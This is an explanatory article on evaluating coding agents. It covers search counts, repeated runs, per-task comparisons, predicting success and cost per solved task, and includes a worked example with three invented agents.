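The report should also specify which commands count as searches, how the program splits chained commands, whether failed searches count and whether the total includes sub-agents. Publishing the logs lets other people recount the searches under different rules.

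When two agents are compared, their search counts should come from the same tasks, because agents search more on harder ones. For each task, the evaluator subtracts one agent's average count from the other's, then averages these differences over all tasks. If both agents attempted every task equally often, this equals the difference between their overall averages. The per-task differences also show whether a few unusual tasks produced most of the gap, and averaging them avoids bias when refusals or crashes remove some runs.

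Some tasks should require little or no searching. When testing web search, Anthropic found that an evaluation containing only questions that need a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything. A coding benchmark could include a task whose description already contains the faulty function, making unnecessary searches easier to recognise.

The evaluator should also report search recall and precision, separately for passing and failing runs. Cost per solved task is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number that passed. An agent with cheap runs can still have a high cost per solved task if it often fails.

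### How many times to run each agent

One run per task gives an unreliable pass rate. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the full benchmark, and a gain of one point about 36. A gain half as large takes four times as many runs to detect because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. On a 500-task benchmark, nine runs means 4,500 attempts per agent.

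Repeated runs use fewer tokens when they cover fewer tasks. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) used logs from earlier runs to choose 10% of a benchmark's tasks. This cut token use by about 90%, with a median error in the pass rate below 5%. That is accurate enough to detect a serious drop after an update, but not a two-point gain. Repeating the same small set reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

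### Testing whether the count predicts success

The evaluator can then test whether the search count adds anything to what the agent and task already reveal. This requires setting aside half of the tasks, along with all their repeated runs, and fitting two statistical models to the other half:

- log-odds of passing = agent's ability + task's easiness
- log-odds of passing = agent's ability + task's easiness + *b* × extra searching

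The evaluator can estimate a task's easiness from how often other agents solve it, even for the held-out tasks. Extra searching is how much more the agent searched in this run than it usually does on tasks of similar difficulty. If *b* is positive, runs with more searching than usual tend to pass more often.

Each model then predicts the results on the held-out tasks. One way to score a prediction is to square its error. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the run passes (0.3²) and 0.49 if it fails (0.7²). If the second model does not have a lower average squared error, the search count has not improved the predictions.

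The count should cover only an early part of the run, such as the first ten actions, because failing can itself lead to more searching. Even a successful test would only show that the count helps predict the outcome of a run. Using the count to rank agents requires the stricter test described earlier, in which an agent's average count must improve predictions of its success on new tasks. That test requires many agents, because each provides only one average.

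Predictions based on task difficulty alone can be hard to improve on. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a study by Al-Haque and Johnson that predicted success from 54 features of each task, including the size and structure of its fix. The predictions had an AUC of 0.863, meaning that a randomly chosen success would receive a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure about 86% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues' combined score for separating passes from failures used the agent's whole run but reached 0.766 on different data.

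### An example with three agents

Suppose three invented agents each attempt the same 200 tasks five times under the same conditions.

| Agent | Pass rate | Searches per run | Search recall | Search precision | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 24 | 85% | 30% | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| Y | 60% | 9 | 84% | 55% | $0.90 | $1.50 |
| Z | 42% | 24 | 50% | 12% | $1.05 | $2.50 |

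X and Z have the same search count, but X solves far more tasks. X and Y solve the same number of tasks, but X searches almost three times as much.

Y found almost as much of the required code as X with far fewer searches, so it is the better choice if the tests capture everything the user cares about. X may have used some of its extra searches to look for other code its change could break. The evaluator could check this by reading a sample of X's logs and asking developers to review fixes from both agents without knowing which wrote them. If X's fixes have fewer hidden problems, they may be worth the extra dollar per solved task.

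Z's low recall suggests that it has trouble finding code. To confirm this, the evaluator averages recall over failed runs alone and gets 31% for Z and 79% for X. A better search tool might therefore help Z, but it would probably do little for X, which usually finds the required code even when its fix is wrong.

Failures like X's are common among strong agents. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 60% to 69% of capable models' failures in two harnesses involved editing the correct functions. Plantenberg and Damonte examined the 216 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed. Language-model judges classified each model as having at least partly identified the cause in more than 85% of them. In one case, both agents correctly identified that a text was too long for a model to process, but cut off the end instead of splitting it into smaller pieces.

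### Reading the count for a single run

A run's search count is high or low only compared with other runs on the same task. Each combination of search count and result has several possible explanations.

| Result | Searches | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Few | The agent found the code quickly, remembered the project, looked up the fix or benefited from weak tests | Whether it opened and edited the required code, and whether the fix passes additional tests |
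| Passed | Many | The code was hard to find, the agent checked its work carefully, or it kept searching after it had finished | How many searches came after it had found all the required code, and what they were for |
| Failed | Few | The agent gave up, refused, crashed or misunderstood code it had found | Search recall, the last few actions and any sub-agent logs |
| Failed | Many | The agent never found the code, did not recognise it or kept trying to repair a bad fix | Search recall, the time of the first edit and whether other agents can solve the task |

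A surprisingly short pass can reveal a problem with the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues describe a passing run on a task from the Python library Requests in which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library's source code. In another passing run, GPT-4.1 took 34 actions and made no edits. If those logs are complete, the tests may have accepted unchanged code, and the runs should not count as successes of any kind. The Requests task accounts for 16 of the 122 passes they classify as lucky.

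When a long run fails, checking search recall is the quickest way to narrow down the cause. If recall is low, the evaluator can look at the agent's search terms and at whether its tools returned misleading results. If recall is high, examining the edits is more useful than examining the searches.

### Ranking agents, diagnosing failures and controlling cost

An evaluator should rank agents' capability by pass rates from repeated runs on the same tasks. The search count can appear in a separate column to describe how each agent works. It should affect the ranking only if it improves predictions on new tasks.

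Diagnosing a failure requires finding where the run went wrong, and a total count doesn't show that. When Shu and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones on the same task, the agents typically first worked on different functions about 20 steps before the failed run ended. Gupta and colleagues instead track how far the code is from a known solution as the run proceeds. A sudden increase in that distance can point to the edit that caused the problem, although an agent sometimes has to move away from one solution to reach another.

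Cost is better measured in money than in steps, because an agent that takes fewer steps can still cost more. On one of JetBrains' private benchmarks, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the same number of tasks. Opus averaged 184 steps and Gemini 271, but an Opus run cost $2.79, more than twice the $1.24 for a Gemini run.

Cost per solved task can also make a weak model look attractive. In a wider comparison by Plantenberg and Damonte, Qwen 3.6 27B solved 38.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 51.5%, but each Qwen run cost 3% as much, so Qwen's cost per solved task was about 4% of GPT-5.5's. That is a large saving if failures are easy to detect and a stronger model can take over the tasks Qwen fails. But if a developer has to review every fix by hand, the time spent on Qwen's additional failures could cost more than the model saves.
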